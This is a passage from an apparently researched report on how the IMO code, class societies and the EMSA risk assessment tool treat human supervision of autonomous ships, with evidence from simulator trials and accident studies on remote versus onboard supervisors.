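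For navigation, the override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. If the cargo ship's navigation computer froze, a stop command sent through that computer would not work. Operators should also be able to check at any time whether the software is behaving correctly.

IMO asks for "an appropriate and effective watch", with duties designed to keep people attentive. Remote operators may keep that watch from ashore or share it with the crew. IMO does not grade the frequency of supervision, so those responsible for a particular ship have to decide whether checking every fifteen minutes is an appropriate watch. A flag state may treat the remote centre as an extension of the bridge, which means the international watchkeeping standards for seafarers also apply there.

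The IMO code is more specific about the system that monitors a ship's stability. A person or an independent supervising function, which may be a machine, should be able to monitor that system continuously and detect when it fails or performs badly, so that failures don't go unnoticed.

IMO treats the distance between operator and ship mostly as a design problem. It asks for a remote control station whose location "does not impact on its ability to control" the ship. The link should keep its capacity after a single failure, and if the connection fails, the ship should enter a fallback state if necessary. Remote operators should have only tasks that they can carry out safely and effectively from the centre. For example, if inspecting a smoking cable requires someone on the spot, that task should stay on board.

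The code also covers the number of ships per centre, which the ABS matrix leaves out. A centre that runs several ships needs a minimum manning document for each one and an overall plan for its watches and other tasks. Its screens should sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass a ship's alerts to another workstation. If a centre's operators are approved for only one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval. IMO does not set a maximum number of ships per operator.

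### Where the master must be

Every ship under the code should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may be on board or at a remote centre. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

If crew or other people are on board, the master should be on board too, for their safety and the safety of operations. People ashore could still supervise the cargo ship's navigation, but if the ship sailed with engineers and deckhands, its master would have to sail with them.

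That doesn't make the master the navigation supervisor. The master could be asleep while an operator ashore follows the traffic. If this operator is the only one designated for the navigation function, ABS rates the function High. If the company also designates the master as an on-call operator, the rating falls to Medium, although both people do much the same things as before.

The rule covers "persons" as well as crew. Read literally, it would require a master on board if two technicians were on an otherwise empty ship during a night passage. It would also require one if an unmanned ship picked up survivors from the sea, yet under the code's chapter on search and rescue, survivors should have a way to communicate with the remote centre. IMO evidently expects some people to be on board without a master, at least for a time.

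### Human oversight and full autonomy

IMO defines an autonomous process as one that can determine its control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions. But it also calls for the responsible crew and remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over, without risk to the outcome of the task. Someone who is always prepared to steer a cargo ship around a ferry presumably has to know about the ferry. The company then still needs a person to follow the traffic, so full autonomy saves it very little. If nobody follows the traffic, the master is responsible for decisions that nobody was in a position to correct.

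The code can be read as allowing a person on call to oversee a fully autonomous function. It limits autonomy to particular functions and specified conditions, so a ship can navigate itself in open water and still need a person near the harbour. People check decisions "as appropriate", which is less than approving each one. They should also have ample time to understand the situation before they take over, and the ship should have fallback states for when it can't stay within its operating limits. DNV's definition of full autonomy fits this reading, since it keeps a role for people in exceptional circumstances.

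This answers the charge of contradiction only for failures that the ship detects. After a silent failure, the person gets no warning and so never starts to prepare. Almost no handover could also meet the standard of "without risk to the outcome". Whether on-call oversight is good enough therefore depends on how quickly people can get ready and how many failures trigger a warning.

In its own brief justification, IMO says that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", but it cites no studies of how well people take over.

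### From a voluntary code to a binding one

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee will next discuss the code at its 112th session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). According to IMO (2026), the committee will re-establish a working group to plan an "experience-building phase", in which countries try out the voluntary code. Work on a mandatory version would follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

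According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the committee recognised that it may have to revisit this timetable. It also decided that it can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete, so the binding rules may come before much of the evidence has been gathered.

The phase will collect operational data that could help show whether the location and frequency of supervision matter. The record attached to a ship's certificate has a "Supervision & Location" column, with an entry for each function, mode and part of the voyage. This should make it possible to separate ships with supervisors on board from those with supervisors ashore. There is no separate column for how often supervisors check the ship, so comparing continuous and periodic supervision would depend on companies choosing to add that information.

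### The schemes side by side

Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, warns in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* that the sector could fragment if every class society, supplier and regulator translates the code into its own terms. The terms already differ. ABS classes an operator ashore who checks the cargo ship every fifteen minutes as RO2 and rates the navigation function High risk. DNV might class the same arrangement as supervised autonomy with off-ship control, without giving it a risk rating or recording the fifteen-minute interval in the notation.

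| Scheme | Does it grade location? | Does it grade frequency? | Does either change a risk rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Yes: on board or remote | Yes: continuous, periodic or on-demand | Yes, both do |
| DNV | It labels control as onboard, off-ship or hybrid, without ranking them | No, though the mode indicates how far a person takes part | No rating in DNV's descriptions; a separate process assesses risk |
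| Bureau Veritas | Yes: four degrees of direct and remote control | Not specified in its summary | Not specified in its summary |
| Indian Register of Shipping | It marks remote control with a suffix, without ranking it | No, but its levels reflect when the operator can intervene | No; a separate assessment covers risk |
| IMO | No, but the ship's record includes the location, and the master should be on board if other people are | No; it asks for an appropriate and effective watch | No; a separate assessment covers risk |

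## How the European risk assessment tool credits a human supervisor

DNV has also built a risk assessment method, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), an EU body. RBAT is meant to help shipping companies, system developers and authorities judge whether an autonomous or remotely operated ship would be at least as safe as a conventional one. EMSA commissioned it in 2020, and it now runs as online software.

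For each way a ship's functions can fail, assessors using RBAT ask who or what would notice the failure and stop it from causing an accident. In most navigation failures, a human supervisor improves the result only if the supervisor adds a means of detection that the assessors have not already counted.

### Why the method leaves out the probability of failure

Engineers can estimate how often a type of pump breaks down from the records of many similar pumps, but software faults are harder to predict. Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025) explain in *RBAT Part 3* that these faults are typically in the system from the start but stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger them. If the coastal cargo ship's software misjudged towed barges only in heavy rain, a hundred dry crossings would not reveal the fault.

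DNV therefore abandoned the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequence, according to EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021). *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which assumes that the failure happens and rates three other things.

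- **Severity** is the worst credible outcome if nothing stops the failure. For harm to people, it runs from Negligible (one minor injury) to Severe (one death or several serious injuries) and Catastrophic (more than one death).
- **Mitigation effectiveness** is the strength of the measures that could stop the failure from becoming an accident.
- **Exposure** is how much of the time the hazard is present, such as other vessels nearby. It is Low below 1 per cent of the operating time in that part of the voyage and High above 10 per cent.

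Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that, under these ratings, the remaining risk may be higher for hitting a canoe than for hitting another ship, even though a ship meets fewer canoes than other ships. At a harbour speed limit of 5 knots, hitting another ship may only injure people, but hitting a canoe can still kill. Canoes may also fail to show up on radar.

### Four kinds of supervision

| Kind | What the supervisor does | On the coastal cargo ship |
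|---|---|---|
| Active human | Watches continuously and can step in at any stage | An operator follows the traffic all night |
| Passive human | Stays available and steps in when the system asks | An operator does other work until an alarm sounds |
| Software | Monitors continuously and steps in without a person | A separate computer stops the ship when it gets too close to another vessel |
| None | Nothing | Nobody monitors the function, and no software does either |

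Active supervision corresponds closely to what ABS calls continuous supervision, and passive supervision to on-demand supervision. The tool has no category for periodic supervision. An officer who checks every fifteen minutes does not meet the definition of active supervision, which requires attention for as long as the function runs. Classifying the officer as passive would be cautious, but it would give no credit for routine checks that might catch silent failures.

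Assessors choose a kind of supervision for each mitigation, so one operator can have several roles. For example, the operator might watch actively for other vessels but rely on alarms for the engines. Supervision counts as passive when software detects the problem and a person decides what to do. The supervisor must always be independent of the person or system performing the task. A company that claims active supervision must write that duty into its job descriptions and procedures.

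### Five ways to detect a failure

Kvinnesland and colleagues list five means of detection that supervisors typically have.

| Means of detection | Example on the cargo ship |
|---|---|
| Alarm from the system that failed | The navigation computer reports its own fault |
| Alarm from another supervisor | A separate collision-warning system alerts the operator |
| Analysis of the data that the system sends | The thruster controller notices that commands have stopped arriving |
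| Comparison of data from different systems | Software compares the satellite position with an estimate from motion sensors |
| Independent observation of what the ship is doing | An operator compares the cameras, radar and chart |

An alarm from the failed system is part of that system's built-in fault handling, so it cannot support an independent mitigation. An alarm from another supervisor can support one, but only if that supervisor can detect the failure by one of the last three means in the table. This matters because the failure may be silent, meaning that the failed system raises no alarm. In an earlier version of the tool, assessors stated for each scenario whether the failure would be silent. According to Hoem and Kvinnesland, assessors now assume that any failure could be silent.

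Software can easily catch some silent failures. For example, a thruster controller can reject a command that is late, corrupted or outside the expected range, but it cannot easily reject a timely, normal-looking command that would steer the ship into a ferry. To catch every error of this kind, a software supervisor may have to be as advanced as the navigation system and work differently from it, or rely on another system that meets both conditions.

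Without such software, someone has to spot the mismatch by comparing the displays and cameras, which according to Kvinnesland and colleagues requires active supervision.

The need for an active supervisor therefore depends on the equipment. If the cargo ship's satellite position drifts by two hundred metres, an independent motion-sensing system could reveal the error and alert an operator on call. Sometimes simple software is enough, such as an emergency shutdown system with its own sensors that can stop a process that exceeds a safe limit, whatever the cause. But stopping is not always safe for a ship, which may drift aground if it cuts its thrusters in a narrow channel.

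### Counting independent mitigations

Built-in fault handling can raise effectiveness from Low to Moderate. Each independent mitigation then normally raises it by one level.

Assessors give no partial credit for a mitigation. It counts only if it suits the failure, is available, keeps working after the failure, and is independent of both the failure and the other mitigations. A joystick backup does not count if it sends its commands through the failed thruster controller. If a mitigation needs a person, assessors also ask whether that person could perceive the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out.

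The same operator can make the decisions in several mitigations, but assessors cannot credit more mitigations than there are independent means of detection. For example, if an operator relies on a single radar alarm to decide whether to turn, stop or anchor, these responses count as at most one mitigation, because all three would fail if the radar missed the other vessel.

In an example from Kvinnesland and colleagues, a ship has no valid voyage plan and could run aground. They propose three mitigations:

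- The navigation system turns the ship or holds it in position after a warning from the grounding and collision avoidance system.
- The remote operator notices the danger on the cameras, radar or chart and intervenes.
- The electronic chart raises a grounding alarm and the operator responds. If the operator does not react within a set time, the navigation system holds the ship in position.

The assessment credits the automatic response and the operator's own observation as mitigations. It does not credit the operator's response to the chart alarm, because the alarm and the avoidance system could fail from the same cause, and the alarm might then be missing when the operator needs it. With built-in fault handling and two credited mitigations, effectiveness is rated High.

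### From effectiveness to a risk level

EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) gives the following matrix. The second column shows what each level of effectiveness requires.

| Effectiveness | Mitigations | Negligible | Minor | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Little or no fault handling | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | Built-in fault handling only | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
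| Medium | One independent | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| High | Two independent | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Very high | Three independent | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Extremely high | Four independent | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A High risk is unacceptable, and the company must reduce it whatever the cost. The company must reduce a Medium risk as far as reasonably practicable, which means taking measures whose cost is not out of proportion to their benefit. A Low risk needs no further reduction.

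This 2022 matrix does not include exposure. The 2025 method has three example matrices, one for each exposure level. The ratings above therefore illustrate how the method works but may differ from those an assessor would reach today.

Assessors using the method often arrive at a Medium rating because few mitigations are truly independent. They should then compare the scenario with the same failure on a conventional ship with a normal crew. If the two are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable.

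### One near-collision with active and passive supervision

A fallback chain is the series of responses available when a ship cannot continue normally. Kvinnesland and colleagues give this example:

1. The navigation system makes an evasive manoeuvre.
2. The navigation system holds the ship in position.
3. The remote operator chooses the heading and speed, and the navigation system follows them.
4. The remote operator orders the ship to hold position.
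5. The ship idles its thrusters while it waits for the operator.
6. The operator steers by joystick through an onboard backup.
7. The operator controls the thrusters directly through a second backup.
8. The operator shuts down the thrusters and prepares for anchoring or towing.

When the ship is fully controllable but heading for a collision, only the first four of these eight responses may be relevant, and none of them will prevent the collision unless a person or a system detects the danger. Assessors therefore count the independent ways of detecting the danger as mitigations, rather than counting each response as one.

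Suppose the cargo ship's voyage-planning system produces a normal-looking route that leads straight towards a man fishing from a small boat, and no alarm sounds. The system's built-in fault handling makes effectiveness Moderate. A separate collision avoidance system can detect the boat by radar and prompt the navigation system to turn, which raises effectiveness to Medium. An operator ashore who is watching the cameras can see the boat and order the ship to hold position, which raises effectiveness to High. A collision could kill one person, so the severity is Severe and the risk is Medium.

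A passive operator looks at the cameras only if an alarm sounds, and only the collision avoidance system can raise one. If that system misses the boat, the ship does not turn and no alarm sounds, so the operator adds no independent detection. Effectiveness falls to Medium and the risk rises to High.

Kvinnesland and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms, saying that choosing passive supervision may lower effectiveness by one level in many scenarios. The reduction occurs only when the passive supervisor depends on a means of detection that the assessors have already counted, or when no alarm would sound.

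The company could compensate by adding another detector, such as a laser scanner with its own computer, that alerts the operator to nearby vessels. If the detector is truly independent, the tool credits even a passive operator's response to its alerts. The table applies the 2022 matrix to these arrangements, and also to a case with a ferry instead of the fishing boat, where a collision could kill many people.

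| Detection equipment | Operator | Effectiveness | Risk: fishing boat | Risk: ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance system | Active | High | Medium | High |
| Collision avoidance system | Passive | Medium | High | High |
| The same, plus independent scanner | Active | Very high | Medium | Medium |
| The same, plus independent scanner | Passive | High | Medium | High |

With the scanner, a passive operator is as effective as an active operator without it. The fishing boat's risk level then no longer depends on whether supervision is active or passive. For the ferry, the type of supervision affects the risk level only with the scanner, because without it the risk is High either way.

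In the 2022 matrix, losing one independent mitigation changes the risk level in only six of the twenty possible cases. A change in supervision can therefore affect safety without changing the risk level.

### Attention counts for more than location

None of the four kinds of supervision depends on where the supervisor is. Kvinnesland and colleagues say a remote operator who cross-checks camera images, radar and position plots is similar to an operator on the bridge of a crewed ship, but they cite no experiment to support the comparison.

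ABS rates the cargo ship's navigation function as less risky with an on-call officer aboard than with an operator ashore who watches continuously. RBAT would tend to favour the operator ashore, at least for silent failures, because it gives more weight than ABS does to knowing that someone needs to take control, and less to being able to do so.

Location can still affect an RBAT assessment. If a failure cuts the communications link, a mitigation that needs the link does not count. The assessors' list of obstacles to effective action also includes limited control because the operator is remote. An officer on the bridge might therefore provide a mitigation that an operator ashore could not. RBAT has no general penalty for being ashore, so the assessors would have to identify the failure in which location matters.

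Kvinnesland and colleagues consider active supervision useful when there is little time to intervene, because the operator has been following events. They consider passive supervision best suited to situations where the operator has enough time to find out what led to the alarm. They do not specify how many minutes are enough, so assessors must judge for each mitigation whether the operator could act soon enough.

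RBAT can also indirectly show the effect of giving an operator more ships. If one operator supervises two ships that enter port at the same time, and both need active supervision there, the operator would struggle to follow both. Mitigations that rely on active supervision may then no longer qualify. The company could stagger the arrivals or redesign the ships so that passive supervision is enough. With passive supervision, however, no mitigation could depend on the operator noticing a silent failure.

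### What the test cases showed

EMSA reports that DNV tested an early version of the tool in three half-day workshops in February 2022. Five DNV specialists took part, though one attended on only two of the days. They applied the method to three fictional fleets: unmanned coastal cargo ships, small passenger ferries without crew, and larger car and passenger ferries with a crewed bridge.

| | Small passenger ferry | Coastal cargo ship |
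|---|---|---|
| Supervision from ashore | Passive | Active |
| Failure | Navigation output is plausible but wrong, with no alarm | Hardware failure stops the detection of other vessels |
| Independent mitigations | None | Operator intervention, holding position, dropping anchor |
| Effectiveness | Moderate | Very high |
| Worst outcome | Multiple deaths | Multiple deaths |
| Risk | High | Medium |

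In the ferry case, the passive operator gets no alarm, so no independent mitigation begins. But the gap between the two results does not measure the benefit of active supervision, because the failures were different and the team analysed the ferry's whole navigation function but only one part of the cargo ship's. A narrower analysis makes independent mitigations easier to find because it involves fewer systems that might have failed.

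The workshops also showed that the early method could be too strict. Propulsion, steering and electrical power are needed both for normal sailing and for most responses to a failure. When the team treated every mitigation that shared these systems as dependent, it could rarely credit more than one or two, and it rated failures with deadly outcomes as unacceptable. DNV changed the method so that assessors analyse these essential systems separately and otherwise assume that they keep working. The ratings are now less pessimistic, but a good rating for navigation is little guide to the risk from a power failure.

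The team found that some scenarios with the same rating differed greatly in how often the ship would meet the hazard, so DNV later added exposure to the method. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that analysing mitigations was the most difficult part in the tests and real projects that followed. DNV responded with more guidance on detection and independence.

### How much rests on expert judgement

The 2022 workshops tested whether specialists could use the method and whether they found its results reasonable. The workshops did not compare the ratings with accidents or with how well real operators detected failures. They also could not show whether separate teams would reach the same rating, because one DNV team did the work.

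Agreement matters because a single yes-or-no judgement can change the risk rating. One team might decide that the remote operator would see the fishing boat on the cameras in time, and rate the risk Medium. Another might doubt that the boat would stand out against the waves, reject the mitigation and rate the risk High. Assessors often have to make these judgements before anyone has chosen the cameras or laid out the operator's screens.

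Kvinnesland and colleagues try to limit this problem by having assessors explain each rating and record their assumptions. These assumptions then become safety requirements for the ship. If it is unclear whether an operator could act successfully, they recommend studying the operator's tasks and likely errors in more detail before assessors count the mitigation.

The method adds one level of effectiveness for any supervisor the assessors accept, whether that operator is alert with clear displays or tired with poor ones. The value of one level comes from IEC 61511, an industrial standard for safety systems, which does not measure how well people keep watch at sea.

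Assessors can depart from the standard scoring if they have stronger evidence. They may give an emergency stop two levels of credit if it meets a demanding reliability standard. For failures that do not involve software control, they may also argue from a low probability of failure. A company with good data on its operators could perhaps make a similar case for them, but Kvinnesland and colleagues do not specify what evidence would be enough.

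## What changes when the supervisor leaves the ship

DNV's risk tool treats an operator ashore much like an officer on the bridge if the operator compares cameras, radar and chart, but ABS gives an autonomous function a higher risk rating whenever its only supervisor moves ashore. Which approach is more accurate depends on how much a supervisor loses by leaving the ship. An officer on board can feel the ship move, look out of the window, use controls that need no data link, and walk to a fire or a broken pump.

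Much of the research compares a conventional crewed ship with an unmanned one run from shore. Besides having its supervisor ashore, the unmanned ship has more automation and nobody aboard.

### The MUNIN shore control trials

MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks) was a European Union project on unmanned cargo ships that would navigate themselves on ocean voyages and report to a control centre ashore. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes trials of a prototype centre with four master mariners (qualified to command ships) and one marine engineer. The five had spent 3 to 18 years at sea and received about two hours of briefing and practice.

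Each operator watched six simulated ships. A dashboard for each ship sorted its data into nine panels, with a green flag for normal operation, yellow for something that needed attention and red for a critical situation. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, played by a member of the project, who could call in a captain or an engineer. Over two days the participants worked through five scenarios:

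- a faulty fuel injection pump
- a water overflow in the engine system
- another ship that failed to follow the collision rules
- heavy weather in which the ship's route-planning software failed
- a precise manoeuvre through a channel to an anchorage, where a crew took over.

Some alarms never appeared, and others came too late for the operators to react properly. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks, and a participant said they would probably miss any alarm that made no sound. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could solve the problem himself and later admitted he had called the captain late. The captain was supposed to make the final decision, but he had not been following the ship and first had to work out what was happening.

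The trials revealed several ways remote supervision can fail, but not how much worse it is than supervision on board, because nobody handled the same scenarios on a bridge. Some of the software was unfinished and malfunctioned, and watching six ships is harder than watching one, wherever the operator sits. A better-designed remote centre could have earlier alarms, audible warnings and clear rules for calling the captain.

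### Motion, sound and smell

One participant complained that "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines", a problem that better alarms would not have solved. Seafarers call the missing skill "ship sense", a feel for how the ship is moving and how it will respond. They develop it from the ship's rolling and pitching, its inertia and the view outside, as well as from instruments. On the coastal cargo ship, an officer who feels the bow slamming into the waves might slow down before any alarm sounds.

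Ship engineers told Man and Persson (2026) that they also use abnormal sounds and smells, such as burning insulation, to detect faults before the readings are bad enough to set off an alarm. The study, *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, drew on visits and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, 27 from navigation and 17 from engineering or technical roles. Both researchers work for the engineering company ABB.

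Accident reports contain similar cases, in which people aboard caught silent failures without waiting for a screen to show them. *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation safety* (Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala, 2017) re-examined a hundred accidents. In one, the crew could deal with damaged cargo only because they noticed an odour. In some of the flooding accidents, the crew discovered a problem that all the sensors had missed.

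The person who notices a hazard on board need not be the supervisor. If a cargo ship's navigation supervisor is ashore but its engineers are on board, an engineer can still smell burning insulation and report it. The ship loses this warning only when the engineers leave too.

Ship sense helps the navigation supervisor in heavy weather and close manoeuvring, where the ship's response to wind, waves and rudder matters from moment to moment, but it is little help in spotting a ferry that will cross the bow in ten minutes.

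Microphones, vibration sensors and cameras can replace some of what the supervisor loses, but only where designers chose to install them. Man and colleagues recommend adding sound, video and perhaps vibrating devices to the control centre. They also want alarms to show how quickly a situation is developing, and to come earlier than on a bridge, because an operator ashore needs more time to understand the problem. These are sensible responses to the problems in the trials, but the trials did not test them.

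Lack of practice can also erode ship sense. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects remote operators to lose it if they seldom have to intervene. An officer on the bridge of a highly automated ship would also get little practice at steering, but would still feel how the ship behaves.

### Seeing through the ship's sensors

A remote supervisor sees the ship's surroundings through equipment on board, and this equipment may be what has failed. The problem features prominently in SAFEMASS, a study DNV carried out for EMSA. In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) imagined three identical unmanned ships sailing between Gothenburg, Sweden, and Frederikshavn, Denmark, all supervised by one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore.

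Specialists from DNV, EMSA, the Norwegian maritime authority and the shipping industry spent two days identifying what could go wrong. DNV then arranged the causes of a collision in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which failures, alone or together, lead to an accident. There were no valid data on probabilities, so the study lists the experts' concerns without estimating how often each would occur.

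One major concern was a silent failure, such as the detection system missing a small boat, because an operator dividing attention among three ships may not be looking. Even an operator watching only one ship may depend on much the same data as the system that failed. If snow has covered the cameras, for example, the operator ashore can't see the boat either.

A human can help when the software can't interpret a clear image. In one of the workshop's scenarios, the ship cannot distinguish kayaks from floating timber. An operator could probably tell them apart at a glance if the image were clear, but might do no better than the software if it were blurred.

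DNV's later risk tool credits only independent means of detection. By that standard, an officer on the bridge has an advantage, because eyesight does not depend on the ship's cameras, computers or power supply, although fog and darkness limit it too. A company can get part of this advantage ashore by giving the operator cameras that the navigation system does not use. Øie and colleagues recommend several independent types of detection equipment, chosen partly for how well they help the operator.

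#### Radar compared with the view outside

Two Japanese simulator experiments come close to comparing a bridge with a remote station. Kato, Fuchi and colleagues (2017), in *Collision Avoidance Judgment at Sea Based on Different Information*, tested 14 trainees who had studied navigation but had no experience at sea. The trainees used either radar or the view outside to decide how to avoid other ships. With one other ship, the source of information made no difference to when they changed course or by how much. With several ships, they decided earlier when using radar.

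An earlier decision is not always better, since the trainees may have understood the traffic less well. Still, the result does not support the idea that working from a screen necessarily slows people down.

Kato, Horiguchi and colleagues (2020), in *Navigation strategy in collision avoidance judgement at sea*, put navigators with different amounts of experience in congested traffic and recorded which ships they paid attention to, what they intended to do, and when and how far they turned. Using radar appeared to produce larger differences between navigators than looking outside did. The source of information affected some highly experienced navigators less, and this was closely related to their situation awareness. Moving supervision ashore could therefore make performance less consistent, especially if the supervisors have little experience at sea.

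Neither experiment isolates the effect of the supervisor's location. Officers on a real bridge combine radar with the view outside, and remote operators usually have cameras as well as radar. The participants also made their own decisions, whereas a supervisor has to notice when a machine has made a bad decision.

An operator can have a direct view of a vessel without being aboard, as in a project that used unmanned scale models on a lake. *Bridge simulator as a training platform for future remotely controlled MASS navigators* reports that remote control by laptop was highly effective for precise manoeuvres such as berthing when the operator could see the model directly. ABS would still call this arrangement remote. Small models on a lake differ greatly from a loaded cargo ship in a crosswind, but the result suggests that a good view can make up for some of what the operator loses by leaving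 the vessel.

#### Decisions that depend on the system

In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, Lynch (2025) argues that decisions will be harder for remote operators because they lack physical cues and depend more on technology. Lynch reviewed earlier research and identified seven factors that influence such decisions: decision-support systems, trust, transparency, teams, the allocation of tasks and roles, accountability, and situation awareness.

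Lynch also studied the crash of an uncrewed aircraft, WK050, by comparing what happened during its landing attempt with what was supposed to happen. In another part of the thesis, Lynch predicts the errors that the design of a ship's remote control centre could cause. This work is more useful for designing a centre than for deciding whether to have one. Most of the seven factors would also affect an officer on the bridge of an autonomous ship, who has to decide whether to trust the machine and may not know why it is making a particular turn.

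Crewed ships also have bad displays. On one crewed hybrid ferry that Man and Persson visited, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, engineers said a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. Man and Persson also visited a remote centre with up to 13 screens at each workstation. If a company sends a ferry's false alarms to a centre that already handles several ships, it worsens a fault that began on board.

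### When the data link is slow or fails

Video takes time to reach the shore, and commands take time to reach the ship. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that a delay of more than about one second might be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. This was their professional opinion, and the researchers did not measure how delay affected performance.

How much a delay matters depends on how much time and space the ship has. At 12 knots, the coastal cargo ship travels about six metres during a one-second delay, which hardly matters when the anchored barge is two miles ahead. When the ship approaches a quay at 2 knots, it travels only about one metre in that second, but it may have only a few metres left.

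Losing the link completely is more serious. Man and Persson saw this happen during a visit to a remote centre, and participants in their study also worried about uneven satellite and mobile coverage along the coast. Suppose the cargo ship's operator has seven and a half minutes to avoid the barge and needs three of them. If the link fails for five minutes just as the alarm sounds, only two and a half minutes remain when it returns, which is too little. An officer on the bridge would have had the full seven and a half minutes.

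A link outage can cause an accident only if the ship needs help while the link is down. If the link is down for one minute in every thousand, and navigation failures occur independently of outages, about one navigation failure in a thousand will begin during an outage. But failures and outages may not be independent, because an electrical fault on the ship could disable the navigation computer and the communications equipment together.

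The ship can at least detect a lost link easily, unlike a drift in its satellite position, and can then enter a fallback state by itself. Because stopping is not always safe, Øie and colleagues expect a ship in busy waters to have at least two fallback states available at any time.

A remote centre also exposes several ships to the same failure. A power cut there could leave all three ships without a supervisor, whereas a blackout on one conventional ship leaves the others unaffected. The SAFEMASS recommendations include a backup workstation at another site and a way to put the whole fleet into a fallback state. DNV also suggests keeping an off-duty operator on call and training the engine operator to supervise navigation if the bridge operator falls ill.

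### Nobody aboard to fight a fire or repair a machine

Crews do a great deal of work that never appears in an accident report. Experts surveyed in the *Project Results Report* (2022) from RISE, a Swedish research institute, listed emergency repairs under way, the lack of a manual override, and the "small stuff" that experienced crew fix easily among the main technical challenges of autonomous navigation. The *Final Report Summary* on MUNIN, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, notes that many ship systems need frequent human intervention to work reliably. An unmanned engine room would have to run for weeks without it.

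The SAFEMASS workshop considered what would happen in an emergency if nobody was aboard:

- After a grounding, the operator could not walk through the ship to check the damage.
- After hitting a kayak, the operator might not know that someone was in the water, and so might not call for help.
- The ship would struggle to rescue people from the water or from a sinking vessel.
- A small fire might grow before a sensor detected it. Even if a sensor found it early, the operator might have to flood the area with a full-scale system when a crew member could have put it out on the spot.

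The fire on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* shows how much a crew can do. In July 2010, three hours after the ship left Port Klang in Malaysia, the crew saw smoke rising from the forward part. They rigged hoses, cooled the surrounding areas and released carbon dioxide into the holds below the fire. With help from other ships and an aircraft, they had the fire under control after 24 hours. For days afterwards, people had to open containers to put out small fires inside. The ship lost about 160 containers.

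A chemical that exploded in the heat probably caused the fire. Its container had been stowed according to the rules of the time. Wróbel and colleagues judge that an unmanned ship would have been just as likely to catch fire but would have suffered more damage. An operator ashore could not have opened containers or moved hoses, and a remote system that could do this work would have had to cover the entire ship. But the one crew member who suffered from inhaling smoke would not have been aboard.

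Duplicate machinery and fixed firefighting equipment can partly compensate for the absence of crew. Keeping some crew aboard is simpler. If the cargo ship's navigation supervisor moves ashore but its engineers and deckhands stay, the ship keeps most of its ability to fight fires and make repairs.

### How a hundred accidents might have gone without a crew

Wróbel and colleagues asked whether each of their hundred accidents would have been more or less likely if the ship had been unmanned, and whether the consequences would have been better or worse if it had still happened. The accidents involved 119 vessels and killed 63 people.

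They assumed a highly autonomous ship that could handle most normal conditions, recognise unexpected situations in ample time and call an operator ashore when necessary. They then classified the causes in each accident report and judged how each would affect such a ship. Their judgements about likelihood were as follows.

| Type of accident | Accidents | Less likely if unmanned | More likely | No clear difference |
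|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

Most of the improvement is in groundings and collisions, many of which followed distraction, poor planning or a failure to keep a lookout. The seven fires that would have been more likely began with technical faults after poor maintenance, which may be harder to avoid on an unmanned ship.

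The consequences look less favourable. Without a crew, 16 of the 24 fires and six of the nine floods would have done more damage. Five fires might have gone better without a crew, because deaths or missing crew members had delayed the release of carbon dioxide. In 11 of the 19 collisions, the outcome would have been the same with or without a crew. Ten accidents would have been both more likely and more harmful without a crew, and nine of these were fires or mechanical breakdowns.

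These results are weak evidence about where the supervisor should be. The fall in groundings comes from assuming that the machine follows a good plan and does not get distracted, and the same machine could work with an officer on the bridge. The greater fire damage comes from having nobody aboard. The hypothetical operator ashore also waits for a call, so the comparison changes the frequency of supervision as well as its location.

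The method probably favours the unmanned ship in one respect, because accident reports cover cases in which the crew failed to prevent an accident but seldom those in which the crew stopped a fault from causing one. The assumption that the ship recognises trouble in time also excludes failures that the ship does not detect, for which a supervisor is most useful.

The sample underrepresents groundings and collisions, the accidents that automation seemed most likely to prevent. They made up 52 per cent of the accidents studied but 73 per cent of accidents worldwide. Wróbel and colleagues considered only about 30 per cent of their results to have low uncertainty. The general finding of fewer navigation accidents but worse fires is more believable than any of the exact percentages.

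### Fewer people in danger

A fire may burn for longer on a ship with no crew, but there are no crew members aboard for it to kill. *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, 2021) estimates how much the absence of a crew matters, using 14,887 serious accidents between 2000 and 2018. The accidents involved cargo, fishing and service vessels and killed 3,306 people. The data exclude passenger ships.

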